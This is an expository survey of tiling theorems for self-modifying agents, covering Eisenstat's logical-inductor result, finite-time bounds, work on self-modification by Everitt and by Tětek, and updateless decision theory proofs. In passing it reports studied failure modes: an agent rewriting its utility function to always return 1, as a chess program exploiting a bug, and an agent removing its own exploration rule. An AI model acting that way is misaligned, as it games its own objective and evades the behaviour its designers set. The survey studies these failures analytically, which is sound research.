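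It also fits poorly with the Vingean principle. The agent does not have to know what it will do later, but it has to value its later choice as accurately as if it knew. Appel finds this worrying, since an agent thinking about its future should not have to replace "I will act" with a specific action.

### The theorem and its proof

Let B be any efficiently computable program that takes the number of a turn and outputs an action, b(t). Given the assumption, the theorem states that

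Eₜ V(h, A) ≳ Eₜ V(h, b(t), …, b(t+c), A)

On the left, the agent makes all its own choices. On the right, it lets B choose for c + 1 turns and then takes over again. In the limit, the agent does not expect to gain by letting B choose.

B can be any efficient program, but when c is fixed, the theorem reduces to the claim that on late enough turns, no list of c + 1 actions looks noticeably better to the agent than deciding as it goes. A program that repeats the list 0, 1, 1 forever, for example, outputs exactly that list starting from every third turn, and two more programs with shifted starting points cover the other turns. There are only finitely many lists of a given length, so some turn is late enough for all of them. The claim resembles Value, the condition that Dorst and his co-authors use for deference, under which a person expects the expert's choice to do at least as well as any fixed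 option. Here the expert is the agent's later self and the fixed options are lists of actions.

The proof works by induction on the number of turns for which B is in control. For a single turn:

1. Letting the agent act is worth about the same as the particular action it will take: Eₜ V(h, A) ≈ Eₜ V(h, ⟨a(t)⟩, A). This is the assumption, applied to the past as it happened.
2. That action has at least as high an estimate as the digit ⟨b(t)⟩ that B would output, because the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate.
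3. The digit ⟨b(t)⟩ is worth about the same as "whatever B outputs on turn t". An efficient program can write down both versions, and they are provably equal, so Theorem 4.8.4 of *Logical Induction*, Linearity of Expectation, makes the estimates converge.

Now suppose the result holds when B is in control through turn t + k. Let s = t + k + 1 be the next turn, when the agent would get control back. The proof has to show that letting B also choose on turn s brings no further gain.

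1. Today's estimate for handing B control until turn s is about equal to what the agent today expects its estimate to be on day s. This is Theorem 4.12.1, the result that an inductor does not expect its estimates to drift.
2. Inside the day-s estimate, the proof separates the agent's action on turn s from everything after it, and replaces the description of B's earlier actions with the digits themselves. Neither change alters the quantity. Theorem 4.8.10, Expectation Provability Induction, by which an inductor learns to respect inequalities that provably hold, carries this over to today's estimate.
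3. The proof replaces "the agent acts on turn s" with the digit ⟨a(s)⟩. This is the assumption again, with B's actions as the altered stretch of the past.
4. By the agent's rule for choosing, ⟨a(s)⟩ has at least as high an estimate on day s as B's digit ⟨b(s)⟩. Theorem 4.8.10 again turns a fact about day s into one about today's expectations.
5. The proof puts the description of B's actions back in place of the digits, as in step 2, and uses Theorem 4.12.1 to return from the expected day-s estimate to today's estimate.

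So letting B choose on turn s is no better than taking control back on turn s, which by assumption is no better than never giving it up. Repeating this argument extends the altered stretch by one turn each time, until the stretch is longer than c and step 3 no longer applies.

The change in magnification between turn t and turn s is harmless because δ shrinks, so an error that is small on the later scale is even smaller on the earlier one. The number of turns must stay fixed so that finitely many gaps can all become small together.

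The agent relies on its later self to pick whichever action looks best on turn s, without ever working out which action that will be. It also trusts its later self's beliefs about how good each action is. Logical induction provides this trust, and the assumption ensures that "my later self picks the best-looking action" is worth as much as the best-looking action.

### The steps that Appel left open

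Step 2 of the induction uses two expectations on day s that converge to each other. To apply Theorem 4.8.10, Appel wants an efficiently computable bound on the gap between them. Appel argues that one exists because a trader could make unlimited money from a gap that closed as slowly as 1/t, but adds that this claim still needs a rigorous check.

The claim is doubtful as stated. Suppose gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on appear on days that are further and further apart. A trader who makes a one-unit bet on each gap earns less than a dollar in total, yet the gap on each such day t may be larger than 1/t.

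Step 3 has a similar difficulty. The two expectations converge there only because the theorem assumes they do, and Appel saw no clear way for a trader to profit from the gap between them. The assumption therefore includes a bound on the rate of convergence.

A neighbouring result in *Logical Induction* seems to solve both problems. Theorem 4.8.11 (Expectation Coherence) applies to any sequence of quantities that an efficient program can describe. If the quantities shrink to zero in every world consistent with the axioms, however slowly, then today's expectations of them also shrink to zero. The gaps in steps 2 and 3 are the results of definite computations, so all consistent worlds agree on them. If this is right, Eisenstat's theorem needs neither the unchecked claim nor the condition on the rate. It still needs the main assumption, that "I act" and "I take this action" converge in value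 after an altered past.

### Rivals that respond to what happens

Appel calls the rivals that the theorem covers "blind". B receives only the turn number as input. It may do a lot of computation with that number, such as computing digits of pi, but the agent can run B in advance and record everything it will do.

Suppose instead that B's action on turn s depends on the inductor's price for some sentence φ that day. For example, B might take action 0 if the price is above 50 cents and action 1 otherwise. The agent can describe this action on turn t, but it can't replace the description with a digit because it doesn't yet know its own later prices. Step 2 of the induction then fails. The same problem arises when B looks at the environment and the environment takes too long to simulate.

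This failure matters because a rival that responds to new information can do better than every script. If φ is equally likely to be true or false, and the right action depends on which, any script is right half the time, while a rival that waits for the answer is always right. The agent also waits, so it may do as well, but the theorem does not prove this. The theorem also cannot be used to compare the agent with a copy of itself that breaks ties in favour of 1 instead of 0, because the copy's actions depend on the inductor's prices too.

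The theorem therefore covers only a narrow set of edits. It gives an agent a reason not to replace its next few choices with a script and then carry on as before. It guarantees nothing about a permanent replacement, or about a successor with its own way of forming beliefs. It also justifies only keeping control instead of giving it to a weaker program, because a logical inductor uses more computing time than any efficient B. It gives a parent that wants to build something smarter than itself no grounds for handing over control. In Appel's view, an agent that can judge only the rivals it is big enough to simulate avoids almost all of the hard parts of tiling.

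### An agent that forgets what it did

The list of past actions grows forever, which raises the question of whether the agent needs most of it. Suppose the sentences about U list only the last few actions and describe everything earlier as "what my algorithm did". This description is accurate for the agent's real past.

It stops being accurate when the agent considers handing over control. Suppose the agent keeps a record of only the last three actions, and on turn 100 it considers letting B choose for five turns. On turn 105 its record will contain B's actions on turns 102, 103 and 104, but it will assume that it made its own choices on turns 100 and 101. Its estimate on turn 105 will therefore be about a world in which B took over two turns late. On turn 100 the agent is considering a world in which B takes over immediately, so the proof can't apply the later estimate to that decision.

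With this shorter record, the theorem covers only about as many future turns as there are actions in the record, however large c is. (Appel allows for an error of one in the exact count.) The obstacle is a general one. An agent normally has good reason to defer to its later self, which has had longer to think, but that reason no longer holds if the later self will predictably have discarded something the agent knows now. Theorem 4.12.1 doesn't help, because it concerns two estimates of the same quantity, and here the quantity has changed.

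Describing the past by pointing to one's own algorithm also causes a problem when the agent rewrites itself. "What my algorithm did" may come to refer to the new program or still refer to the old one, and the quantity the agent cares about may no longer match what its rewritten self does. Appel keeps the description correct across rewrites by defining the history through the whole chain of programs, so that the first program chooses the first action, its successor chooses the second, and so on.

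### A world that punishes the predicted action

The main assumption can fail even for the agent's real past. Suppose the environment contains a simulation of the agent. On each turn, the environment gives a reward of 0 if the agent's action matches the simulated agent's, and 1 if it doesn't. The agent always matches its simulation, so it always gets 0 and learns to expect 0 from acting.

After each turn, the agent can compute the utility the other action would have given, which is always 1. Like the agent whose predictor puts $1,000 in the box it won't take, it ends up taking each action about half the time, in a pattern it can't predict. Each action would therefore have given 1 on about half of the turns, so the agent assigns an expected utility of ½ to "I take 0" and ½ to "I take 1", even though it assigns 0 to "I act".

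The theorem's conclusion is false in this environment, as well as unproved. If the environment keeps simulating the original agent, a script that always takes 0 earns an average of ½ per turn, while the agent earns nothing, so the agent is right to want to hand over control. Any tiling theorem therefore needs a condition that excludes such cases, and Appel counts this among the obstacles that a cleverer proof cannot remove.

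An agent that conditions on its own action avoids the mismatch. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Appel's follow-up, presents the same situation as a game of matching pennies against a powerful predictor. If the agent supposes that it picks heads, it concludes that the predictor foresaw heads, and likewise for tails. It therefore expects 0 from heads, 0 from tails, and 0 from picking either, so the estimates agree. But the agent still has a reason to rewrite itself if the predictor watches only the old program, so the follow-up needs a separate fairness assumption that an action is worth the same whether the agent's usual rule or some other program selects it.

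### Attempts to go further

The follow-up changes more than the way the agent estimates utilities. On each turn the agent now picks an action together with the program that will choose next, and it picks the pair with the highest expected utility. The aim is to show that an agent of this kind always picks another maximiser as its successor. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that some action followed by a different kind of successor, C, looks strictly better than the same action followed by a maximiser.
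2. Before the next turn, the agent runs C far enough to find out which action and which successor C would pick.
3. A maximising successor could make the same picks. By fairness they would be worth just as much, and a maximiser takes the best pair available, so by the estimates of that turn it does at least as well as C.
4. The agent trusts those later estimates, so it must already rate the maximiser at least as highly, which contradicts the supposition.

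The second step, which the follow-up calls strategy stealing, partly deals with blind rivals. The agent only needs its successor to be able to work out a rival's next move in time to copy it. It no longer needs to know the rival's actions several turns ahead. Appel's example is an environment that rewards a particular dance. An agent that half remembers the steps might gain by turning itself into a program that knows them, but if it can look up that program's next move, it can do the dance and stay a maximiser. The maximiser still has to be powerful enough to run all its rivals. The proof covers only one turn ahead, so it does not have to add up errors over many turns.

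The proof relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. It also fails if the agent explores, because an exploring agent sometimes passes over the best option. Without exploration, however, the agent's conditional estimates may be nonsense. The weakest point is probably the trust needed in step 4, which has to hold conditional on what the agent does. A commenter objected that inductors do not have this property in general, because they never become certain of a true sentence that their axioms leave undecided. Appel replied that the proof needs the property only for facts that are settled by the next turn, but later reported being less confident of it.

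Nobody appears to have published a correction or a stronger version of Eisenstat's theorem. In 2024 Demski still described it as a limited result and hoped to improve on it substantially. The theorems that Demski and colleagues published in 2025 take a different approach, based on updateless decision theory, and leave a tiling theorem for computationally uncertain agents as a conjecture. One of their assumptions, Faith in Joint Argmax, plays much the same role as Eisenstat's assumption about "I act", since it requires an agent to value the outcome of its own maximising at least as highly as the best specific option. A later draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, also builds on the updateless theorems and tries to replace that assumption with something an agent can learn.

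## Guarantees in the limit and guarantees at a finite time

Eisenstat's theorem implies that after some turn, no short script looks noticeably better to the agent than its own judgement. The theorem does not identify that turn, but an agent deciding on turn 1,000 whether to rewrite itself needs to know whether it has passed.

### What "in the limit" leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard definition of a limit, so an inductor learns a pattern if, for every margin of error ε, there is a day N after which its error stays below ε. The definition sets no bound on N. By their Theorem 4.6.1, a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. The inductor with all its prices set to zero on day 23 is one case. Someone could replace its first billion days of prices with noise, or only the prices on the day the agent considers a rewrite, and every limit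 theorem about it would still hold.

One might hope to calculate N, but Proposition 5.5.1 shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every provable sentence φ and every ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. A program could then find out whether any given sentence has a proof by running two searches side by side:

1. It looks for a proof of φ. If it finds one, it answers yes.
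2. It runs the inductor and looks for some ε and some day after f(φ, ε) on which φ costs 1 − ε or less. If it finds them, it answers no, because a provable sentence would cost more by then.

One of the searches always succeeds. If φ has no proof, its price converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds once ε is small enough. But no program can decide provability in a theory like Peano arithmetic, so f cannot exist.

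This argument relies on sentences that no general method can settle. An agent's questions about its next few actions are usually easier, since a long enough computation would answer them. So the proposition doesn't rule out a useful bound for such questions, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't provide one. They expect a trade-off between how long an inductor runs each day and how fast its prices converge, and leave it as an open problem.

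The logical induction algorithm illustrates how late convergence can be. On day n it uses only the first n traders on its list. If the trader that would exploit a certain mistake about rewrites is number one trillion, it has no influence on prices until day one trillion. If someone changed the algorithm to add no more traders after that day, the proof that it is a logical inductor would fail, but prices on the first trillion days would stay the same.

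A different kind of finite-time bound does follow from the construction. The combined trader always gains less than $1. It includes the copy of trader k with loss limit b, at a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and the rest of it never loses more than $2. So on every day

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · (profit of the copy) − 2 < 1, and therefore profit < 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

Trader number 20, with a loss limit of $1, can never make more than about $6.3 million. If every 10-cent error in a family of prices gives this trader a riskless profit of 10 cents, the inductor can make at most about 63 million such errors after the trader joins. The bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, so one may still fall on the day of the rewrite. The profit bound also grows quickly with the trader's number, reaching about $7.6 × 10³⁰ for trader number 100.

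Waiting longer between decisions helps protect against traders with more computing time. According to the forum post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, an ordinary inductor's prices, read only on a much sparser sequence of days, form an inductor that even traders with exponential computing time cannot exploit. This guarantee also holds only in the limit.

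### Trust over a growing horizon

For a stretch of c turns, the main assumption of Eisenstat's theorem has to hold after each of about 2ᶜ altered pasts. That is about a thousand conditions for c = 10 and over a billion for c = 30. If c is fixed, all these conditions hold closely enough from some day on.

An agent that plans a lasting change needs trust over a long stretch, but Appel explains why letting c grow with the turn number t fails to provide it. This fails even though the proof would then need only those altered pasts that an efficient program could produce, so there need not be exponentially many conditions. Suppose one new condition joins the list each day, and condition number k takes 2ᵏ days to hold approximately. On day 1,000, only nine of the thousand conditions hold, and on day one million, only 19 of the million do. Every condition holds eventually, but the share that holds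 keeps shrinking.

Appel compares the agent to a swimmer who wants to reach a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but still stay on land for fear that they will decide to stop partway and drown.

Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying on land 0.5 and drowning 0. The crossing takes 100 strokes, and before each one the swimmer is 99 percent sure of choosing to go on. The chance of arriving is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the swimmer stays on land. The swimmer would hand control to a script that always keeps swimming, if possible, because that would be worth 1. If the swimmer's trust in each stroke later rises to 99.9 percent but the island is by then 1,000 strokes away, the chance of arriving is still about 0.37. If the distance keeps growing in this way, the swimmer's trust in each stroke can approach certainty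 without making the swimmer any more confident of arriving.

As in a chain of successors whose risk of failure halves with each generation, doubts of 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on add up to only 0.02, so the chance of success stays above 0.98 forever. It is not enough for the doubts to approach zero. Doubts of 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on do that too, but their sum grows without limit, so the swimmer is certain to stop eventually. (It would take about 10³⁰ strokes for the chance of still swimming to fall to one half.)

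To obtain the halving doubts from a theorem, one would have to prove several things that the limit theorems don't provide:

- The agent can compute a bound on the doubt at each step on the day it decides.
- Each bound holds for all the relevant altered pasts at once, given that the earlier steps went well.
- The bounds add up to less than the advantage the agent expects from keeping control.
- If a successor has a different design, the bounds cover that design too. For the doubts to halve, each generation has to be about twice as reliable as the one before.

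The profit bound shows that an inductor's errors on a family of riskless bets have a finite sum. But for trader number 20, the upper bound on that sum is 6.3 million, and the swimmer needs 0.02.

Discounting, which gives later utility less weight, can produce the halving on its own. In the utility function that illustrated Eisenstat's theorem, each turn matters half as much as the one before. If every later choice falls short by at most e on the magnified scale of its own turn, the total shortfall on today's scale is at most e + e/2 + e/4 + …, or 2e, however long the horizon. One would still have to prove that a single small e bounds the shortfall at every step. Even then, the later errors would be small on today's scale only because the agent gives those turns little weight today.

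### Agents that choose almost perfectly

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also studies self-modification, but without logical uncertainty, in agents that can calculate every expected value exactly. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and the policy that will make the next choice. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, reduces the weight of each later step.

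The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it does best by installing one that always returns 1. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this and then has no reason to play good chess. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if it will keep following its present policy, so it is indifferent between edits and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function and takes into account that its later choices will follow the edited policy.

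Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 16 that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts acts just as well by the original utility function. If a new policy would do worse after some possible observation, it has a lower expected value, because every such observation has a positive probability. The agent therefore won't choose it.

The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's choices produce, so an edited policy may act badly in situations the agent never reaches. It also assumes that the agent knows what each edit does and that the environment does not respond to the edits themselves. The second assumption excludes a predictor that reads the agent's code. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may remove its own exploration rule.

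Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is slightly less than perfect. In one of their four models, the agent's choice at the start may fall short of the best available by up to ε in expected discounted utility. By their Theorem 7, the agent's expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to its original policy, is at most

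min( ε/γᵗ⁻¹ , 1/(1 − γ) )

A loss of δ at step t is only γᵗ⁻¹δ when discounted to the first step. The total loss from the agent's first choice is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could ever lose.

With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can lose is 100. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the start, about 15 after 500 steps, and 100 after about 690. Making the agent a hundred times more accurate, with ε = 0.001, delays the possible loss of 100 by only about 460 steps. Tětek and colleagues also construct cases that come very close to the bound.

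A single choice can cause the whole loss here, whereas in the swimmer's problem small doubts multiply. On its first step, the agent could install a successor that works perfectly for about 690 steps and earns nothing after that. Valued from the first step, this is a loss of 0.1, which is within the allowed error. That is acceptable if the designers care about discounted utility itself. But if they added the discounting only to make the calculation manageable, the agent has given up nearly everything they wanted.

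In the other three models, the agent maximises perfectly but has slightly wrong information. The table gives the bounds on the loss, with examples for a correct discount factor of 0.99 and, where it applies, ε = 0.001.

| Flaw | Limit on the loss | Example, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.001 at first, 100 after about 1,150 steps |
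| Utility is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Predictions are wrong by up to ε at each step | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 18 |
| Discount factor is 0.98 instead of 0.99 | Does not depend on t | 42 |

Some of these losses are large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.98 prefers 35 good steps followed by nothing over 35 empty steps followed by good ones forever. With the correct factor, its choice is worth about 30 and the alternative about 70. But the limits on these losses don't grow over time, because the agent's later selves maximise by the same slightly wrong standard and have no reason to drift from it.

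Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. An agent built on a logical inductor has imperfect knowledge, but it doesn't clearly belong in the safer group. The limits in the table apply only if the agent's predictions are nearly right in every history, including those it never reaches, and a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that on any given day. The agent's beliefs also change as it thinks, so a choice that is best by today's estimates may be only nearly best by tomorrow's. However, the limits describe the worst case, and the model leaves out people who could correct the agent.

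### Rewrites that cannot be undone

A learner corrects its mistakes by facing similar questions repeatedly. Some of an inductor's guarantees, such as that its errors average out, also require each answer to arrive before the next question. But a permanent rewrite happens only once, and its results come too late for the agent that chose it to learn from them.

The market has the same problem. If the agent decides against a rewrite, a trader who correctly bet against it gets only a refund, as with any untried action. If the agent goes ahead and the new program doesn't run the inductor, the market no longer exists, so the trader can't collect. Either way, the traders who favoured the rewrite lose nothing.

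Theorem 4.6.1 makes this worse, because it shows that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Any finite list of prices could therefore be the start of some logical inductor. An agent that shuts down its inductor on day 1,000 has used only 1,000 days of prices, so the logical induction criterion places no constraint on the beliefs behind its decision.

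If the successor keeps the same inductor running, the criterion still applies. The inductor may eventually learn that the rewrite was a mistake, which helps if the successor can and will reverse it. The agent could instead practise on edits it can undo, or on copies of itself, and treat the permanent rewrite as another question of the same kind. It would then have to assume that permanent edits turn out like temporary ones, which it could not test without making a permanent edit.

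### Using limit theorems to judge a design

The best argument for limit theorems is that they show which faults more thinking cannot fix. The agent that always takes the $5 never learns better, even with unlimited time. An agent with a fixed exploration rule would still give up utility to remove the rule after it had learned everything else. Limit theorems can also show that something is possible. Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can come to trust its later beliefs without contradiction, which was not obvious given the results of Gödel and Löb. Theorists in other fields have often proved that a method works eventually before they found out how fast. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a limited version of logical induction, with simple traders and approximate prices, to see whether it learns well in practice.

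However, the limit theorems are very weak evidence that a particular agent is safe. An inductor can satisfy all of them even if its prices are noise for a billion days, and an agent that relies on it could make an irreversible mistake on any of those days. A bound on how an algorithm's running time grows is often a good sign, because the algorithm usually turns out to be usable on inputs of ordinary size. Inductors offer no similar reason for optimism, since even a computable bound on their convergence is impossible in general.

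Failure in the limit is not always enough reason to reject a design either. The swimmer with doubts of 0.01, 0.01/2, 0.01/3 and so on is certain to stop eventually, but has an 87 percent chance of completing a million strokes. Such a failure is a strong reason to reject a design when the fault is present from the beginning, as with the exploration rule that costs the agent an average of five cents a day.

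Explicit finite-time bounds are possible for agents that revise their own procedures, if one assumes enough about the agents. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that use feedback to write new procedures for themselves while the underlying model stays fixed. The paper bounds the agent's regret over T tasks, which is its expected total loss minus that of the best procedure in a comparison class. Each comparison procedure runs on the history that its own actions produce, so a permanent mistake by the agent counts against it on every later task.

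The bound is the sum of separate allowances for good procedures the agent has not yet written, for tasks it misses while writing them, for differences between a procedure as planned and as carried out, and for the after-effects of switching. Li and colleagues checked the whole chain of proofs with the proof checker Lean, but the proofs are conditional on these allowances. If the after-effects of each switch can add as much as 1 unit of loss and the analysis allows a switch every 100 tasks, the bound still permits an excess loss of 0.01 per task, however many tasks there are.

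This is not a tiling theorem, because it does not address whether the agent would want to replace the rule that controls when it writes and uses procedures. A similar bound for an agent built on a logical inductor would have to account for the errors in its estimates on each day up to T, and the logical induction criterion does not bound those errors.

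## Tiling theorems for updateless agents

An agent may want to rewrite itself even if all its estimates are perfect. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent with unlimited computing power takes both boxes, even though it would earlier have preferred to make its later self take only one. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* deal with flaws like this, which more computing power would not fix. They contain no limits or error terms because they concern agents that can calculate every expected utility exactly.

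Demski described the programme behind these theorems in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), which invited people to join a project on the tiling problem. The project aimed to develop decision theories inspired by updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to do what its prior would have wanted it to do in its situation, and to prove tiling theorems for them. Demski regarded tiling as a severe test that most existing decision theories fail. UDT looked like a good candidate, but nobody had shown that it passes. A few months earlier, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), he had written that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and that its stability was "only a conjecture". One commenter thought the conjecture was probably false.

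*Seeking Collaborators* also explains why reflective oracles, an earlier mathematical tool from researchers at MIRI, were not enough. Reflective oracles let an agent have exact beliefs about agents like itself, but they assume a kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. A trustor with this ability could foresee everything the trustee will do, so a tiling theorem for it would not satisfy the Vingean principle.

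### Agents that wish they had bound themselves

People sometimes want to bind their later selves because their preferences will change. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introductory forum page, gives the example of someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, because the value they place on a reward is inversely proportional to the wait. This person prefers $200 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52. But one day before the $100 is due, the waits are one day and eight days, and the person values the $100 four times as much as the $200. They would therefore sign a binding contract today to wait for the $200 if they could.

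An agent can be in the same position even when what it wants doesn't change. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows all of this.

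Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and being one that refuses is worth nothing. If the coin lands heads, a causal or evidential agent updates on this, sees that paying would only lose it $10, and refuses. Before the flip, the same agent would have accepted any edit costing less than $45 that forced it to pay. So neither decision theory tiles here, even though the agent's utility function stays the same and none of its beliefs are mistaken.

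Threats and contracts cause the same problem. An agent may deter an attack by promising to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, retaliating would only leave it worse off. A causal or evidential agent would then back down. Others can predict this, so the agent would like to remove its ability to back down.

One response is that the two kinds of theory answer different questions. Refusing is the best action once the coin has landed heads, and paying is part of the best policy, so both recommendations can be right. Demski argues against this in *Coherent Care* (2026). He thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice should not set some of its decisions against others. Even if both recommendations are right, separating the questions does not help with tiling, because an agent has a reason to edit itself if its best action differs from the one its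 best policy prescribes.

UDT removes this reason by evaluating every choice from its prior. The agent that has seen heads still compares $45 with nothing, so it pays. However, UDT needs a prior, whereas causal and evidential agents can work from their present beliefs. *Coherent Care* calls this a real disadvantage, since it is unclear what an agent's prior is in real life, or which mathematical truths it should already contain.

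### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Wei Dai introduced UDT in 2009. His first version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. Write E(u | o ↦ a) for the agent's expected utility, according to its prior, on the supposition that it responds to observation o with action a. When the agent observes o, it takes

π*(o) = the available action a with the highest E(u | o ↦ a)

where π* is the agent's actual policy. The supposition is that the agent gives this response whenever it observes o. In counterfactual mugging, supposing that it pays when asked also changes what Omega does after tails, which is why the estimate is $45. The definition is circular, because the agent has to reason about the output of the very rule it is running, but a program can do this if it contains a description of its own code.

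Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Let q be the probability the agent gives to its other instance pressing red, and suppose that its own choice tells it nothing about the other one. Then

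- red is worth 5q
- green is worth 10(1 − q)

and red is better when 5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q is above two-thirds. If q is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2. An agent with this belief at both choices presses red twice and earns $5, and each instance turns out to be right about the other.

The problem arises only because the agent can tell the two choices apart. If the experimenter didn't say which time it was, both choices would be responses to the same observation. UDT 1.0 would then compare $10 with $5 and press green.

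In 2010 Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E(u | π* = π)

In the button problem there are four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT 1.1 picks the one that presses green twice.

An agent that uses UDT 1.0 may therefore want to edit itself. Suppose that at the first choice it can both press green and rewire itself to press green at the second. Doing both is worth $10, while its best option without rewiring is worth $4. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases by assumption.

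### Edits and effective policies

In *Understanding Trust*, an observation includes everything the agent remembers, and a policy assigns one action to each observation. A policy-point is an observation paired with the action taken in response, so a policy is a set of policy-points.

Each self-modifying action m has a list of policy-points that it forces into the agent's policy. It also has a look-alike, m̂, which appears identical from the outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, if m is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot convincingly pretending to do so.

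Any policy π that contains self-modifying actions has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without them. The construction replaces one self-modifying action with its look-alike, and each response that the action edits with the response it forces, then repeats until no self-modifying actions are left.

Take an agent that expects a counterfactual mugging and can rewire itself before the coin lands:

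| Observation | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | rewire itself to pay | pretend to rewire itself |
| Omega asks for $10 | refuse | pay |

The left-hand policy never leads to a refusal, because the edit overrides it.

The procedure must end and give the same result whatever the order of replacement. It would go on forever if one edit forced a second edit that restored the first. Demski and colleagues therefore require whoever sets up a decision problem to choose available actions that rule this out. They leave time and causality out of the formalism, so the set-up must also prevent an edit from changing an action the agent has already taken. Edits always work, and the change an edit makes cannot depend on the existing policy.

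### Fairness and Theorem 1

No tiling theorem can hold in every environment, because an environment could punish agents that don't modify themselves. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem "fair" if success depends on how well the agent chooses. A fair problem can punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for running on the wrong kind of chip or being written in C++. Their first fairness assumption applies this idea to whole policies.

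Policy Fairness: if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | π* = π₁) = E(u | π* = π₂).

This assumption still allows predictors. Omega can reward an agent for what it would do in a situation that never arises, as long as Omega ignores how the agent acquired that disposition. The assumption does exclude the environment that undermined Eisenstat's theorem, which rewarded the agent for acting differently from a simulation of its original program. In that environment, always taking action 0 earns the reward only if the agent modifies itself to do so, because otherwise the simulation also takes action 0.

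Everitt and colleagues, whose theorem relies on a similar assumption, also considered adding a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. They preferred not to, because some self-modifications are useful, such as one that speeds up the program while barely changing its behaviour, and it may be hard to exempt only those from the penalty.

*Coherent Care* builds fairness into the definition of a decision problem. The problem can depend on what the agent's decision procedure would do in any number of situations, but not directly on the procedure's source code. The essay adds that it seems unfair to give an agent false information and then blame it for choosing badly. This matters for Policy Fairness, which is a condition on the agent's expectations and not directly on the world. An agent that wrongly believes its environment is fair still satisfies the condition, and it may choose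 not to edit itself when an edit would have helped.

Theorem 1 states that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy π that contains self-modifying actions.
2. Its effective policy eff(π) contains none, so there is nothing left to replace, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility.
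4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification.

In the mugging example, rewiring oneself to pay is worth $45, and so is simply paying when asked.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of much the same form. Its agent picks each action together with the policy it will use from then on, and changes its policy only for a strict gain in value. The paper proves that such an agent does not modify itself, and so does not swap its utility function for one that is easier to satisfy.

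Demski and colleagues find Theorem 1 unsatisfying because the agent delegates nothing. It fixes every response in a single calculation, so no decision has to rely on another. Powerful agents cannot work like this. With 100 possible observations and two actions for each, an agent would have to compare more than 10³⁰ policies. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation, and the Vingean principle requires a tiling theorem to allow for that. UDT 1.0 is a better model in this respect because it decides on each response separately while still uncertain about the others.

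### Theorem 2 and the coordination assumption

Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0 and needs an assumption that excludes cases like the button problem with q = 0.8.

Policy Coordination is the condition that if a policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π*, then E(u | o ↦ π(o)) ≥ E(u | o ↦ π*(o)) for every observation o.

In words, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. This is false when q = 0.8. Pressing green twice is the better policy, at $10 against $5, but pressing green looks worse at each choice, at $2 against $4.

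Theorem 2 states that an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold.

1. Suppose that at some observation o the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary action. Then π*(o) = m.
2. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy eff(π*) is exactly as good overall as π*.
3. By Policy Coordination, the response of eff(π*) to o therefore looks at least as good as m.
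4. But that response is not self-modifying, which contradicts the first step.

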